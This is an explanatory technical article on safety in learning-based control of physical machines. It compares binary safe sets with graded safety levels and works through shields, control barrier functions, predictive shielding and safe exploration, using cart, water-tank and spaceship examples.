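# Graded Safety Levels and Binary Safe Sets in the Control of Physical Systems by Learning Controllers

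## What it means for a state to be more or less safe

A learning controller is a program that operates a physical machine and uses data to improve. Engineers have used such controllers on quadrotors, race cars and power electronics, where a bad command can wreck the machine or hurt someone nearby, so they tend to add a separate safety method. The usual method sorts the machine's possible states into safe and unsafe and blocks any command that would lead to an unsafe one. Other methods define several safety levels and permit different behaviour at each. In both cases, the designer must define what makes one state safer than another, and papers use "safety level" for several different quantities.

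### A cart, a wall and a controller

Take a cart on a straight track that ends at a wall. Its *state* is the set of variables that describe it at one moment: here the distance to the wall, $p$, and the speed towards the wall, $v$. An *action* is a command the controller can give, in this case an acceleration or deceleration of at most $\bar u$. The *dynamics* are the rule that turns the present state and action into the next state. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, their tutorial on the field, write this rule as

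$$x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k, w_k),$$

where $x_k$ is the state at step $k$, $u_k$ the action and $w_k$ a disturbance, such as a slippery patch of track. A controller, or *policy*, is a function from states to actions.

An engineer can write that function by hand. In *reinforcement learning*, a program finds it by trial and error. It tries actions, records the results, receives a numerical reward that encodes the task, and increasingly chooses actions that have led to more reward. Schoellig and colleagues demonstrate this on a simulated cart with a hinged pole on top. The program can push the cart left, push it right or do nothing, and its reward is highest when the pole is upright and turning slowly and the cart is near the middle. With a set probability, the program acts at random instead of using what it has learned. It might never find better actions without this randomness, but random actions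 also produce bad runs, and performance can get worse for a while in the middle of training.

A bad run in simulation does no damage, but a real cart can hit a wall, and nothing in the learning procedure prevents it. Penalizing collisions in the reward makes them rarer but does not rule them out. Schoellig and colleagues compare families of learning methods by the guarantees they offer, and they list "none intrinsic" for model-free reinforcement learning, which builds no model of the dynamics.

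### Safe now and safe later

A designer starts from the *failure set*, the states that the system must never enter. For the cart, these are the states with $p < 0$, where it has gone into the wall. Some papers define the safe states as all those outside the failure set. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does so, but adds that some of them inevitably lead to failure.

Suppose a cart is moving toward a wall at $v = 4$ m/s and can brake at up to $\bar u = 2$ m/s². It needs $v^2/(2\bar u) = 16/4 = 4$ metres to stop. At 3 metres from the wall, it has not touched anything or broken any rule, but even full braking only slows it to 2 m/s by the time it hits. Derajić (2026), in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, works through the same example and draws the boundary of the states from which the cart can stop in time. The boundary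 is a parabola because stopping distance grows with the square of the speed. Roboticists call the states from which the cart cannot stop in time *inevitable collision states*.

Driving data also contains states in which a collision may already be unavoidable. *ReactBench-AD* (2026) tests whether driving models react to an object inserted into the car's path. With a look-ahead of half a second, no constant deceleration up to 8 m/s² prevented the collision in 22% of the samples in one of its data sets and 28% in the other. There were no such samples at longer look-ahead times. The check covers only braking along the car's recorded path, so swerving might have prevented some of these collisions.

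The designer therefore needs a set of states that the system can stay inside. A set is *forward invariant* under a given controller if every trajectory that starts in the set remains in it. If the controller is not yet fixed, the corresponding property is *controlled invariance*, which means that from every state in the set, some available action keeps the system in the set. The *safe set* of a binary safety method is the set of states that the method treats as acceptable and tries never to leave. Unless that set is controlled invariant, the system will sooner or later reach a state where no action can keep it inside. *Safe Value Functions* (2021) makes this point against the naive rule of avoiding the failure set one step at a time.

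Many sets qualify. The states in which the cart stands still short of the wall form one, and it is useless, because the cart may never move. The largest one goes by the name of maximal safe set or, in the mathematics of viability theory, viability kernel. With $\mathcal{C}$ for the states outside the failure set, it is

$$\mathcal{S}^\star = \{x \in \mathcal{C} : \text{some admissible sequence of actions keeps the system in } \mathcal{C} \text{ forever}\}.$$

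For the cart, $\mathcal{S}^\star$ contains every state short of the wall in which the cart is at rest or moving away from it, and every state in which the cart is approaching it and $p \ge v^2/(2\bar u)$. Outside $\mathcal{S}^\star$, the system has already failed or will fail in finite time, whatever the controller does.

The boundary of the safe set depends on assumptions about the system. If the track is wet and the brakes manage only 1 m/s², the stopping distance from 4 m/s becomes 8 metres, and a cart at 6 metres that was safe can no longer stop in time, although its position and speed are the same. A designer who can bound such disturbances may use a robust version of the set, which is smaller because it includes only states from which control can succeed against every disturbance within the bound. Both versions take a lot of computation. The standard technique, Hamilton–Jacobi reachability,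 works backwards from the failure set over a grid of states. Derajić puts its practical limit at roughly five or six state variables, and a robot that discovers obstacles as it moves would strictly need a new solution after every observation.

### Options, harm and confidence

A state is either in $\mathcal{S}^\star$ or not. At 4 m/s, a cart 4.1 metres from the wall and a cart 40 metres away both belong to the set, but few people would call them equally safe. Safety levels are ordered classes of states meant to capture such differences. Depending on what the designer chooses to measure, the levels can reflect how many safe options remain, how severe the harm would be, or how far the controller's own estimate can be trusted.

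*A Learnable Safety Measure* (Heim, von Rohr and colleagues, 2019) defines $\Lambda(s)$ as the quantity of actions at state $s$ after which the system can still avoid failure for good. This is a count when actions are discrete and a length or volume when they are continuous. The paper's example is a spaceship hovering above the ground that can fire its thrusters at either of two strengths or let itself fall. State 5 is the crash. In state 4 the ship has not crashed, but no thrust will save it, so $\Lambda(4) = 0$. In state 3 exactly one action averts the crash. The ship can stay there forever, but it can never return to the higher states, where more actions are safe, and a single wrong action makes a crash inevitable.

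The same measure works for the cart. Suppose the cart approaches at 4 m/s and the controller chooses an acceleration between −2 and +2 m/s² twice a second. At 8.5 metres or more, every choice leaves the cart able to stop. At 6 metres, only the half of the range that does not speed the cart up leaves it able to stop. At 5 metres, about a quarter of the range does, and at 4 metres, only full braking does.

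A threshold $\lambda$ on this measure defines levels. Heim and colleagues state that a system at a level above $\lambda$ can always choose actions that keep it there. This does not follow from their definition alone. $\Lambda$ counts the actions that lead to any viable state, including a state with only one option left, so a state may have three such actions that all lead to states with $\Lambda = 1$. A level based on options therefore needs a separate invariance check before it is treated as a region where the system can remain.

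$\Lambda$ is zero in every lost state because no options remain, so it cannot rank these states, but they can be ranked by severity. Under full braking from 4 m/s, a cart that starts 3 metres from the wall hits it at 2 m/s, while one that starts 1 metre away hits it at about 3.5 m/s. Severity also depends on what hits what. *Risk Estimation for Automated Driving* (2026) covers each of two cars with three circles and gives each of the nine pairings its own severity weight, so a blow to the driver's door need not count the same as a blow to the front. *EPSM* (2025), a metric for the perception systems of self-driving cars, has five "safety levels" that measure injury, from no harm or minor bodywork damage up to a collision that is probably fatal. It combines severity with a separate score for criticality, which stands in for probability.

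The car industry's functional safety standard, ISO 26262, rates a hazard separately by severity, by exposure (how much of the time the hazardous situation can arise) and by controllability (how likely a typical driver is to prevent the injury). Controllability is similar to the options count, but the standard applies it to hazards at design time, not to states at run time. Van Eikema Hommes (2016) argued in *Assessment of Safety Standards for Automotive Electronic Control Systems* that severity could serve as the only measure when statistically valid probabilities are unavailable. This is a sensible fallback for a design review, but rating a moving cart's states by severity alone would give the same result whether a person was 9 metres ahead or 90.

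Confidence enters because a learning controller has to estimate all of this. Derajić warns that a small error in a learned safety value can, near the boundary, flip its sign and label an unsafe state safe. Heim and colleagues accordingly use two thresholds. Their cautious set admits a state–action pair $q$ only if

$$\mathbb{P}[\Lambda_Q(q) > \lambda] > \gamma,$$

where $\Lambda_Q(q)$ is the options measure at the state to which $q$ leads, $\lambda$ is the amount of room required and $\gamma$ the confidence required. A pair can fail this test because it leads somewhere tight or because the algorithm has hardly any data about it, and the failed test does not reveal which. Confidence can also govern a controller directly. Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, describe a quadrotor controller that multiplies its learned correction by a factor between 0 and 1. Where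 confidence in the learned model is low, the factor drops towards 0 and the quadrotor flies on the policy that engineers designed from prior knowledge.

These orderings can contradict each other. Suppose three carts are each moving at 4 m/s. Cart A is 4 metres from a thick foam buffer and has accurate sensors. Cart B has equally accurate sensors and is 9 metres from a person standing on the track. Cart C's camera is dazzled by the sun, and its best estimate is that it has 30 metres of clear track with foam at the end. A is the least safe by remaining options, because it can only brake fully, while B still has all its options. B is the least safe by severity, because hitting the foam would injure nobody, and C is the least safe by confidence. Ranking the three on a single scale requires deciding how many lost options are as bad as an injury. The resulting number also doesn't show that A has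 to brake at once, B has time to slow gently, and C needs a better view of the track.

### Guarantee strength

Brunke and colleagues also describe three "safety levels", but theirs grade how strongly a method guarantees a constraint, not how safe a state is. *Guarantee strength* is a less confusing name. In their notation, $c_k^j(x_k, u_k, w_k)$ is the value of constraint $j$ at time step $k$, and the system satisfies the constraint when this value is at most zero. For the cart, the value could be $-p$.

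At Level III the method guarantees satisfaction, for every constraint and every step up to the horizon $N$:

$$c_k^j(x_k, u_k, w_k) \le 0.$$

Level II requires satisfaction only with a stated probability $p^j$ between 0 and 1:

$$\Pr\!\left(c_k^j(x_k, u_k, w_k) \le 0\right) \ge p^j.$$

A constraint that holds with high probability at each step can be much less likely to hold throughout a run. If violations at different steps were independent, a constraint that holds with 99% probability at each step would hold throughout a run of 100 steps only about 37% of the time.

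At Level I the method merely encourages satisfaction. It can allow a violation of size $\epsilon_j \ge 0$ and charge for it, through a penalty in the objective that is zero only when every $\epsilon_j$ is zero:

$$c_k^j(x_k, u_k, w_k) \le \epsilon_j.$$

Alternatively it can limit the expected total over a run to a budget $d_j$:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{N-1} c_k^j(x_k, u_k, w_k)\right] \le d_j.$$

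A limit on average cost still allows a very costly run. If ninety-nine runs cost nothing and the hundredth costs 100 units, the average still meets a budget of one unit per run. Penalties, however, can do more than encourage a system to satisfy a constraint. Schoellig and colleagues point out that in convex optimisation problems, a large enough linear penalty gives the same solution as the hard constraint whenever the system can satisfy that constraint.

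The strength of a guarantee and the safety of a state vary independently. A cart 40 metres from the wall has a comfortable safety margin, but its guarantee is weak if its policy was learned from collision penalties. A braking rule with a correct model gives a strong guarantee even when the cart is 4 metres from the wall and has very little margin. Strong guarantees also depend on assumptions: a Level III guarantee that depends on braking at 2 m/s² does not hold on the wet track. One system often combines guarantees of different strengths, typically with hard limits on the actuators and soft constraints on the state.

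In 2021 Brunke and colleagues placed reinforcement learning methods that discourage danger at Level I. Most methods at Levels II and III started from a prior model of the dynamics or added a certified correction to the learned controller's output. Five years later, this division largely remains. According to Schoellig and colleagues, reinforcement learning has safety guarantees only where designers bring them in from control theory, and preserving those guarantees while a system keeps learning in operation is an open problem. A safety filter, which checks each action and changes it if it is unsafe, need not slow learning. In their cart-and-pole example, the program with a filter kept the cart within its permitted stretch of track and reached high rewards after fewer interactions than the program without one. The filters they describe all keep the system inside a single invariant set. Some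 compute that set in advance, some describe it with a barrier function, and others, including some shields, verify only that a backup trajectory to safety still exists.

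## How a binary safe set limits a learning controller

A safety filter can check the actions of the *nominal controller*, the one that pursues the task, in several ways. A shield looks up each action in a precomputed table. A control barrier function reduces the check to one inequality, and a predictive shield simulates an emergency manoeuvre. The choice of method affects *permissiveness*, which is how much of the state and action space the filter leaves to the nominal controller. It also affects what happens if the system still ends up outside the safe set.

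### Shields

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) explains shielding with the example of a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. When the inlet valve is open, 1 to 2 litres flow in per second, and the outflow is always 0 to 1 litre per second. The valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds to limit wear, and the tank must never overflow or run dry. A reinforcement learning program operates the valve and has to learn how to save energy, because the designer does not know how the heater's energy consumption depends on the water level.

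To build the shield, the designer writes the safety rules as an automaton, a device with finitely many states that follows a run step by step and enters an error state as soon as the run breaks a rule. The designer also supplies an *abstraction*, a coarse finite model of how the tank can behave. A program combines the two into a game. On each turn, the environment chooses the next water-level reading from those the abstraction allows, and then the controller chooses a valve position. The controller wins if the game never reaches an error state. The game has 602 states. The controller can win from most of them whatever the environment does, and those states form the *winning region*, the game's version of a robust safe set.

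The program finds the winning region by elimination. Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*, set out the standard procedure. It starts with $S_0$, the set of all states that break no rule, and repeatedly computes

$$S_{i+1} = \{x \in S_i : \text{for some action } u, \text{ every possible next state lies in } S_i\}$$

until a pass removes nothing. Take the hovering spaceship from the previous section, which crashes in state 5. The first pass removes state 4, where every thrust setting leads to the crash. The next pass keeps state 3, because one of its three actions avoids state 4, and the procedure stops. The shield permits an action only if every state it could lead to is in the remaining set, so in state 3 it deletes the other two actions.

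In the tank, the shield prevents the valve from being opened when the level is above 93 litres. The wear rule requires an open valve to stay open for three seconds, which can add 6 litres if no water flows out, enough to fill the tank from 94 litres. A level of 94 litres breaks no rule, so a filter that checked only for overflow would let the valve open, and the wear rule would then prevent it from closing in time. When the level is low, the shield keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, because up to 3 litres can drain away before a closed valve may open again.

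A shield can sit before the learning program and give it a list of permitted actions, or sit after it and replace any unsafe action it chooses. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) surveys these methods under the names masking, replacement and projection (substituting the nearest safe action). When the shield replaces an action, the designer has to decide what reward the program should record for its original choice. Alshiekh and colleagues describe two options, a penalty or the reward the substitute earned. If the program records the substitute's reward, nothing discourages it from proposing unsafe actions. A penalty does discourage them but does not guarantee that they disappear from the final policy, so in both cases the shield has to stay on after training.

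Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shield interferes as little as possible. It removes an action only if that action could lead to a violation in some environment that fits the abstraction. This is a strong result, but its value depends on how good the abstraction is. To shield a machine with continuous states, Corsi and colleagues divide the state space into a grid. The shield forbids an action throughout a cell if it is unsafe from any point in that cell. A finer grid allows some of the safe actions that a coarser one forbids, but it takes longer to compute.

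New obstacles are also a problem for a table computed in advance. Corsi and colleagues compute one shield for each possible obstacle beforehand and combine the relevant ones as the robot discovers them. The program then has to run the elimination again on the combined table, because the shields may have no permitted action in common. In some state, for example, one shield may permit only a left turn and another only a right turn. In their robot navigation experiments, the advance computation took minutes and each update took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds, up to five times faster than computing a new shield from scratch. The robot keeps using its old shield until the new one is ready. The old shield treats everything beyond the range of the sensors as unsafe, so a slow update delays the robot without endangering it.

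### A margin instead of a label

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, the grid method from the previous section, assigns each state a number where a shield's table has only a yes or a no. The designer starts with a function $\ell(x)$ that gives the distance from state $x$ to the failure set and is negative inside it. The value function is the smallest distance that the system will ever reach if the controller does the best it can:

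$$V(x) = \max_{u(\cdot)} \; \min_{t \ge 0} \; \ell(x(t)).$$

With disturbances, the calculation becomes a game in which the disturbance minimizes the same quantity, as in *Timely Activation of Safety Filters via One-Step Reachability Expansion* (2026). $V$ is non-negative at states where the system can avoid failure and negative where it cannot. Derajić notes that over an infinite horizon, the states where $V$ is non-negative are exactly the maximal safe set.

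For the cart approaching a wall at speed $v$, with distance $p$ and maximum braking $\bar u$, the best the controller can do is brake fully, so

$$V = p - \frac{v^2}{2\bar u}.$$

The two safe carts from the previous section, 4.1 and 40 metres from the wall, travel at 4 m/s and brake at 2 m/s². They need 4 metres to stop, so their margins are 0.1 and 36 metres. A cart 3 metres from the wall has a margin of −1 metre. The computation behind a binary set can therefore already contain a continuous measure of safety, and the designer discards most of that information by keeping only the sign.

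Using the whole value function is not straightforward either. *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) points out that the controller the calculation produces never lets $V$ fall. While the cart is moving towards the wall, any action short of full braking reduces $V$, so the cart would needlessly have to brake fully even at 40 metres. Designers usually avoid this by switching the filter on only near the boundary. The cart then follows the nominal controller until it is about 4 metres from the wall, and brakes as hard as it can from there.

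### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function allows the margin to shrink, but more slowly the less of it remains. Let $h$ be a smooth function of the state that is non-negative exactly on the safe set. Let $\alpha$ be a strictly increasing function with $\alpha(0) = 0$. The filter accepts an action $u$ in state $x$ only if the resulting rate of change of $h$ satisfies

$$\dot h(x,u) \ge -\alpha(h(x)).$$

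The usual choice is $\alpha(h) = \gamma h$ with a constant gain $\gamma > 0$. Far inside the set, $h$ is large and may fall quickly. At the boundary $h$ is zero, so the condition becomes $\dot h \ge 0$ and $h$ may not fall at all. The set is therefore forward invariant. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (Xu, Tabuada and colleagues, 2016) proves this using a theorem of Nagumo. For the linear choice, it also follows directly from the bound $h(t) \ge h(0)e^{-\gamma t}$, which the condition implies and which keeps $h$ nonnegative if $h(0) \ge 0$.

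Xu and colleagues contrast this with an earlier condition that required $\dot h \ge 0$ everywhere. That condition makes every smaller set $\{h \ge c\}$ invariant as well, so the system can never get closer to the boundary than it already is. The relaxed condition only requires the safe set itself to be invariant. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) calls a function that satisfies the relaxed condition a *zeroing* control barrier function because it is zero at the boundary, where reciprocal barrier functions go to infinity.

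The filter does not have to reject an action outright. It can look for the permitted action closest to the one that the nominal controller proposed:

$$u^\star = \arg\min_{u \in U} \; \|u - u_{\mathrm{nom}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot h(x,u) \ge -\alpha(h(x)),$$

where $U$ is the set of actions that the machine can carry out. If the action enters the dynamics linearly, as a force or a motor torque typically does, the constraint is linear in $u$ and the problem is a *quadratic program*, which computers solve fast enough to repeat at every control step. Xu and colleagues apply this to a car with adaptive cruise control. The following distance is a hard constraint and the driver's chosen speed is a soft one, so the car gives up speed whenever it can't have both.

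### An object approaching a wall

Moon, Orosz and Fathy (2026), in *Designing Barrier Functions for Graceful Safety Control*, work through an example simple enough to solve by hand. An object moves along a line, and the controller sets its speed directly, $\dot x = u$, with no limit on the speed. The wall is at 1 metre. The nominal controller steers towards a target at 0 metres, behind the wall, with the command $u_{\mathrm{nom}} = -0.5x$, so without a filter the object would hit the wall. The designer wants the object to stay at 3 metres or more and chooses $h = x - 3$ with a gain of 3 per second. The barrier condition then reads $u \ge -3(x-3)$, and the solution of the quadratic program is simply the larger of two numbers:

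$$u^\star = \max\{-0.5x,\; -3(x-3)\}.$$

| Position | Nominal speed | Lowest permitted speed | Applied speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | −5 m/s | −21 m/s | −5 m/s |
| 5 m | −2.5 m/s | −6 m/s | −2.5 m/s |
| 3.5 m | −1.75 m/s | −1.5 m/s | −1.5 m/s |
| 2 m | −1 m/s | +3 m/s | +3 m/s |

Negative speeds point towards the wall. The filter changes nothing at 10 or 5 metres. The two expressions are equal at 3.6 metres, where the object is moving at 1.8 m/s, and the filter sets the speed from there. After another $t$ seconds, the distance to the boundary is $0.6e^{-3t}$ metres, which is about 3 centimetres after one second and never reaches zero.

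The safe set here is binary, since a position is safe if it is at least 3 metres and unsafe otherwise. The filter still responds gradually, reducing the object's speed in proportion to the remaining distance, and it begins while the object is inside the set. The gain determines how early this happens. The filter would take over at 6 metres with a gain of 1 per second, and at about 3.16 metres with a gain of 10, which is close to an abrupt stop at the boundary. A designer who only wants the machine to behave more cautiously as it approaches danger can therefore use a single set with a moderate gain instead of several safety levels.

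A real controller issues commands at intervals, and this limits the gain. If the controller held each command for half a second, an object at 3.5 metres moving at 1.5 m/s would travel 0.75 metres and end up at 2.75 metres, outside the set. Schoellig and colleagues give the barrier condition for discrete steps, which adds the requirement $\alpha(r) \le r$ so that $h$ cannot fall below zero in one step. With a gain of 3 per second, the controller must therefore update at least three times a second.

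In the row for 2 metres, the object is outside the safe set. There $h = -1$, so the condition requires $h$ to increase, and the filter reverses the object at 3 m/s. After one second it is within 5 centimetres of the boundary. Xu and colleagues prove that, in general, if the barrier condition also holds in a region around the safe set, a system in that region converges back to the set. This is an advantage because a sudden gust or another car cutting in can put a system outside its safe set without any controller error.

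But the pull back does not limit how far out the system may go first. Suppose a steady push that the filter's model does not include adds $d$ metres per second to the object's motion towards the wall. The object then settles where the filter's command balances the push, at $3 - d/3$ metres. A push of 1.5 m/s holds it at 2.5 metres, and a push of 6 m/s carries it to the wall. This agrees with Xu and colleagues' proof that, if the disturbance is small enough, the system converges to an enlarged set whose size grows with the disturbance. The wall's position does not appear in $h$, so the filter would issue the same commands if the wall were at 2.9 metres. Moon and colleagues use this example, and a version in which the controller sets the acceleration, to argue for a second, failsafe boundary at the wall.

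### Finding a barrier function that works

The wall example avoids the main practical difficulty because it puts no limit on the speed. A function $h$ is a valid control barrier function only if, in every state where the filter may have to act, at least one action in $U$ satisfies the condition. Otherwise the quadratic program will at some point have no solution, probably when the system is in danger. Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, stress that a geometric rule such as "stay three metres away" does not by itself guarantee such an action.

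For the cart, whose controller sets the acceleration and whose brakes have a limit, the distance $p$ alone will not do, since it takes no account of the brakes. The value function $h = p - v^2/(2\bar u)$ does work, and the barrier condition then limits the acceleration $a$ towards the wall to

$$a \le \bar u\left(\frac{\gamma h}{v} - 1\right).$$

Suppose the gain is 1 per second and a cart that can brake at up to 2 m/s² is moving at 4 m/s. At 12 metres from the wall, the filter limits acceleration to 2 m/s², which is already the cart's maximum, so the filter has no effect. At 8 metres the cart may no longer accelerate, at 6 metres it must brake at 1 m/s², and at 4 metres it must brake fully. It never has to brake harder than it can. This is also the compromise between braking at 40 metres and braking only at the last moment. *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters* mentions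 recent methods that combine value functions with barrier conditions for this purpose.

The cart is an easy case because its stopping distance has a simple formula. Nobody has such a formula for most nonlinear machines, and Schoellig and colleagues describe a choice between two methods. A reachability computation approximates the largest safe set, but the computation required grows exponentially with the number of state variables. A barrier function needs less computation, but it is generally hard to construct and usually certifies only part of the largest set. Once the designer has the result of either method, checking an action takes little computation.

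*A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2025) lists two open problems for filters of this kind in reinforcement learning: feasibility (whether the program has a solution) and deadlock (the system getting stuck). The object in the wall example gets stuck harmlessly, creeping towards 3 metres and staying there because its target lies behind the wall. A robot whose target lies behind a pillar could get stuck in the same way, even though a path around the pillar exists, because the filter only changes the current action as little as possible and doesn't plan a route.

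### Predictive shielding

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, 2019) avoids computing a large safe set. The designer supplies a small safe set and a *backup policy*, a controller that brings the system into that set and can keep it safe there indefinitely. At each step, the algorithm predicts the state the nominal action would lead to, then simulates the backup policy from that state for up to $N$ steps. If the simulated run reaches the small safe set without passing through an unsafe state, the algorithm applies the nominal action. Otherwise, it applies the backup policy in the current state.

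The proof of safety is by induction. The system starts in the known safe set. The algorithm accepts a nominal action only after checking that the backup policy succeeds from the next state. When it applies the backup policy instead, it continues a run that has already passed this check. The system can therefore always return to the known safe set. The states from which the backup policy succeeds form a larger safe set, which nobody has to write down explicitly.

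Suppose the cart's backup policy is full braking, and the known safe set is the states in which it stands still short of the wall. The cart is 8 metres away at 4 m/s, and the nominal controller proposes to accelerate at 2 m/s² for half a second. This would bring the cart 2.25 metres closer and raise its speed to 5 m/s, from which it needs another 6.25 metres to stop. Because the total is 8.5 metres, the simulated cart hits the wall and the shield brakes fully. This correction is much bigger than safety requires, because an acceleration of 1.6 m/s² would have passed the check. A *predictive safety filter*, which Schoellig and colleagues also describe, would find a smaller correction like this. It optimises a whole sequence of actions so that the first is as close as possible to the proposed one and the last ends in the known safe set. For nonlinear machines, this means solving a hard optimisation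 problem at every step, whereas Bastani's check is a single simulation whose running time grows in proportion to $N$. If the simulation takes too long, the algorithm can stop it and treat the action as unsafe.

The method's success depends on the backup policy. For a car, braking hard may be enough. For a running robot, Bastani suggests one policy that brings the robot to a standstill and another that keeps it standing. Reinforcement learning can produce the stopping policy. If the learned policy is poor, more simulations fail and the nominal controller gets less freedom, but the method still never adopts an unproven manoeuvre as its plan. The standing policy needs more care. The slightest disturbance topples an upright pole on a cart, for example, so Bastani adds a feedback controller and computes a region around the upright position in which that controller provably keeps the pole up.

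Simulating from the current state alone also makes new obstacles easy to handle, because they are included in the next simulation. However, the check only tests a backup manoeuvre that starts one step from now, and this manoeuvre can fail even where the nominal controller would have been safe. Kim and colleagues simulate a robot in a narrow corridor with a pocket in one side. An obstacle as wide as the corridor sweeps through repeatedly at twice the robot's top speed, and the backup policy retreats to the pocket. Under predictive shielding, the robot went back to the pocket every time the obstacle approached and never reached its goal. A related method called gatekeeper also tests later moments for switching to the backup policy, and accepts the nominal controller if switching at any of them works. The robot with this filter retreated to the pocket once, then left it and reached the goal.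 Both robots stayed safe, so the filters differed only in permissiveness. If gatekeeper searches too short a horizon, it behaves almost like the simpler shield.

Backup policies can also enlarge the safe set of a barrier function. *Predictive control barrier functions for piecewise affine systems with non-smooth constraints* (2025) describes the standard method. The designer finds a barrier function with a small safe set, then extends the set to all states from which the backup policy safely brings the system into the original set within a fixed time.

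### When the model is wrong

Shields, barrier functions and predictive shields all depend on a model of the machine. Krasowski and colleagues conclude that hard guarantees are available only with a *conformant* model, one whose predictions include everything the real system can do. The model may be much simpler than the real system. The filter will then reject some safe actions, but it must never accept an unsafe one. In traffic, designers often weaken the safety requirement to "legal" safety, which does not count unavoidable collisions caused by other road users as violations.

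The shield for the water tank makes this dependence explicit. In the game, the controller automatically wins any run in which the tank does something the abstraction rules out. This rule is sensible because no controller can win against a tank that may do anything. But it also means the guarantee ends the first time the tank departs from the abstraction, for example when the inflow reaches 3 litres per second.

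Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, try to keep a shield useful when friction, gravity or mass changes. Their program estimates the current dynamics from the machine's recent movements and predicts where each candidate action would lead. It adds a safety margin based on how wrong its recent predictions were and filters out actions that fall short of it. In simulated robot tasks, including some with dynamics outside the training range, this achieved a better trade-off between reward and safety than the methods they compared it with. They prove a bound on the average rate of violations that depends on the prediction error. This is far weaker than a guarantee of no violations, but it is probably the most one can expect when the program has to learn the dynamics as it runs.

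A wrong model can also put the system outside its safe set, where each filter responds differently. The shield of Corsi and colleagues has no entry for such states, so it specifies no action. Bastani's algorithm uses the backup policy whenever the simulation fails, with no guarantee that the policy will succeed. A zeroing barrier function specifies a way back to the set, which the machine can follow if it is strong enough. None of these filters distinguishes outside states where the machine can still avoid damage, such as the object at 2 metres in the wall example, from those where damage is certain.

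## Classifying states by whether damage can still be avoided

Hans, Schneegaß and two colleagues at Siemens wanted a reinforcement learning program to be able to try unfamiliar commands on an industrial plant without damaging it. Their 2008 paper, *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, classifies states by whether the controller can still avoid damage and whether a single wrong action would take that ability away.

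### Fatal, supercritical, critical and safe

A *transition* is one step of a run and consists of a state, an action, a reward and the next state. A transition is *fatal* if its reward is below a threshold $\tau$ that the designer sets. A state is *supercritical* if no policy that starts there can guarantee that a fatal transition will never occur. A state is *critical* if it is not supercritical but at least one of its actions is fatal or supercritical. Every other state is *safe*.

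An action is classified by the worst outcome it could lead to. It is fatal if it could produce a fatal transition, supercritical if it could lead to a supercritical state, critical if it could lead to a critical state, and safe otherwise. Here "could" means with any probability above zero. This standard is so strict that if gusts of unlimited strength are possible, however rare, every state of a quadrotor in flight is supercritical.

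| Class of state | What the controller can still do | What a safe policy does there |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Take any action without forfeiting safety | Takes only safe actions, so it stays among safe states |
| Critical | Avoid damage, if it chooses correctly | Returns to a safe state in finitely many steps, none of them fatal |
| Supercritical | Nothing that guarantees safety | Never gets here from a safe or critical state |

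The cart from the first section approaches the wall at 4 m/s and chooses an action twice a second. It is supercritical when it is less than 4 metres from the wall, critical from 4 metres up to 8.5 metres, and safe at 8.5 metres or more.

The outer limit of the critical zone depends on how long an action lasts. If the controller chose an action ten times a second, the worst single action would do less harm and the zone would end at 4.82 metres. A critical state is one wrong action away from being lost, and a fast controller's actions are very short, so a designer who wants the cart to become cautious well before the wall cannot rely on this definition.

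Hans and colleagues call a problem safely explorable only if a safe policy exists and the exploration starts in a safe state. The first condition excludes some systems that could run forever without damage, such as the hovering spaceship of Heim and colleagues. Its state 3 is critical, and no policy leads from there to a safe state, so the spaceship has no safe policy by this definition.

### How the program explores

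The program starts with no information about the class of each state or the dynamics, so it needs a way to assess an action before taking it. Hans and colleagues use a *safety function*, written $R^{\pi}_{\min}(s,a)$, which estimates the lowest reward the machine would receive if the controller took action $a$ in state $s$ and then followed the backup policy $\pi$. The program learns this function from its own runs by recording the lowest reward that followed each action. An action whose estimate is below $\tau$ counts as unsafe.

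The estimate is based on one particular backup policy taking over after the action, so a poor backup policy leaves the program less to explore, as in predictive shielding.

The backup policy takes over when the program reaches an unknown state and so cannot tell which actions are safe. It has to bring the machine back to familiar, safe territory. A plant that already runs usually has a conventional controller, which can do this job if it acts safely. Otherwise the program has to learn a backup policy from recorded data, and ordinary reinforcement learning is unsuitable for this, because it maximizes the expected sum of rewards and may accept one disastrous step in exchange for many good ones. Hans and colleagues therefore alter the Bellman equation, the rule that relates the value of an action to the values of the actions after it:

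$$Q^*_{\min}(s,a) = \min_{s'} \min\left[ R^a_{s,s'},\; \max_{a'} Q^*_{\min}(s',a') \right].$$

Here $R^a_{s,s'}$ is the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ with action $a$. The inner minimum takes the smaller of this reward and the highest minimum reward that the controller can guarantee from $s'$ onwards. The outer minimum selects the least favourable next state. Rewards are not summed, so good steps cannot compensate for a bad one. The backup policy picks the action with the highest $Q^*_{\min}$ in each state.

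Any constant below the lowest possible reward also satisfies this equation, which is presumably why Hans and colleagues specify a "non-trivial" solution. A computation that starts with high values and lowers them step by step finds the useful solution. This solution closely resembles the value function of Hamilton–Jacobi reachability in the previous section, with the reward in place of the distance to the failure set. The equation favours policies that avoid low rewards but, unlike the definition of a safe policy, does not require them to return to a safe state.

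With these two components, Hans and colleagues consider the safety problem essentially solved. They add a plan for exploring gradually, which assigns each state a level. The start state has level 0. If an action the program tries in a state of level $l$ leads to a new state, the new state gets level $l+1$. A new state reached while the backup policy is in control gets the same level as the state before it. The program tries every action it classifies as safe at one level before it moves to the next. To return to a state with untried actions, it searches a graph of the transitions it has recorded, or learns a separate policy that is rewarded only for reaching that state.

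These levels count exploratory steps from the start and do not measure safety, so a level-1 state may be critical and a level-30 state may be safe.

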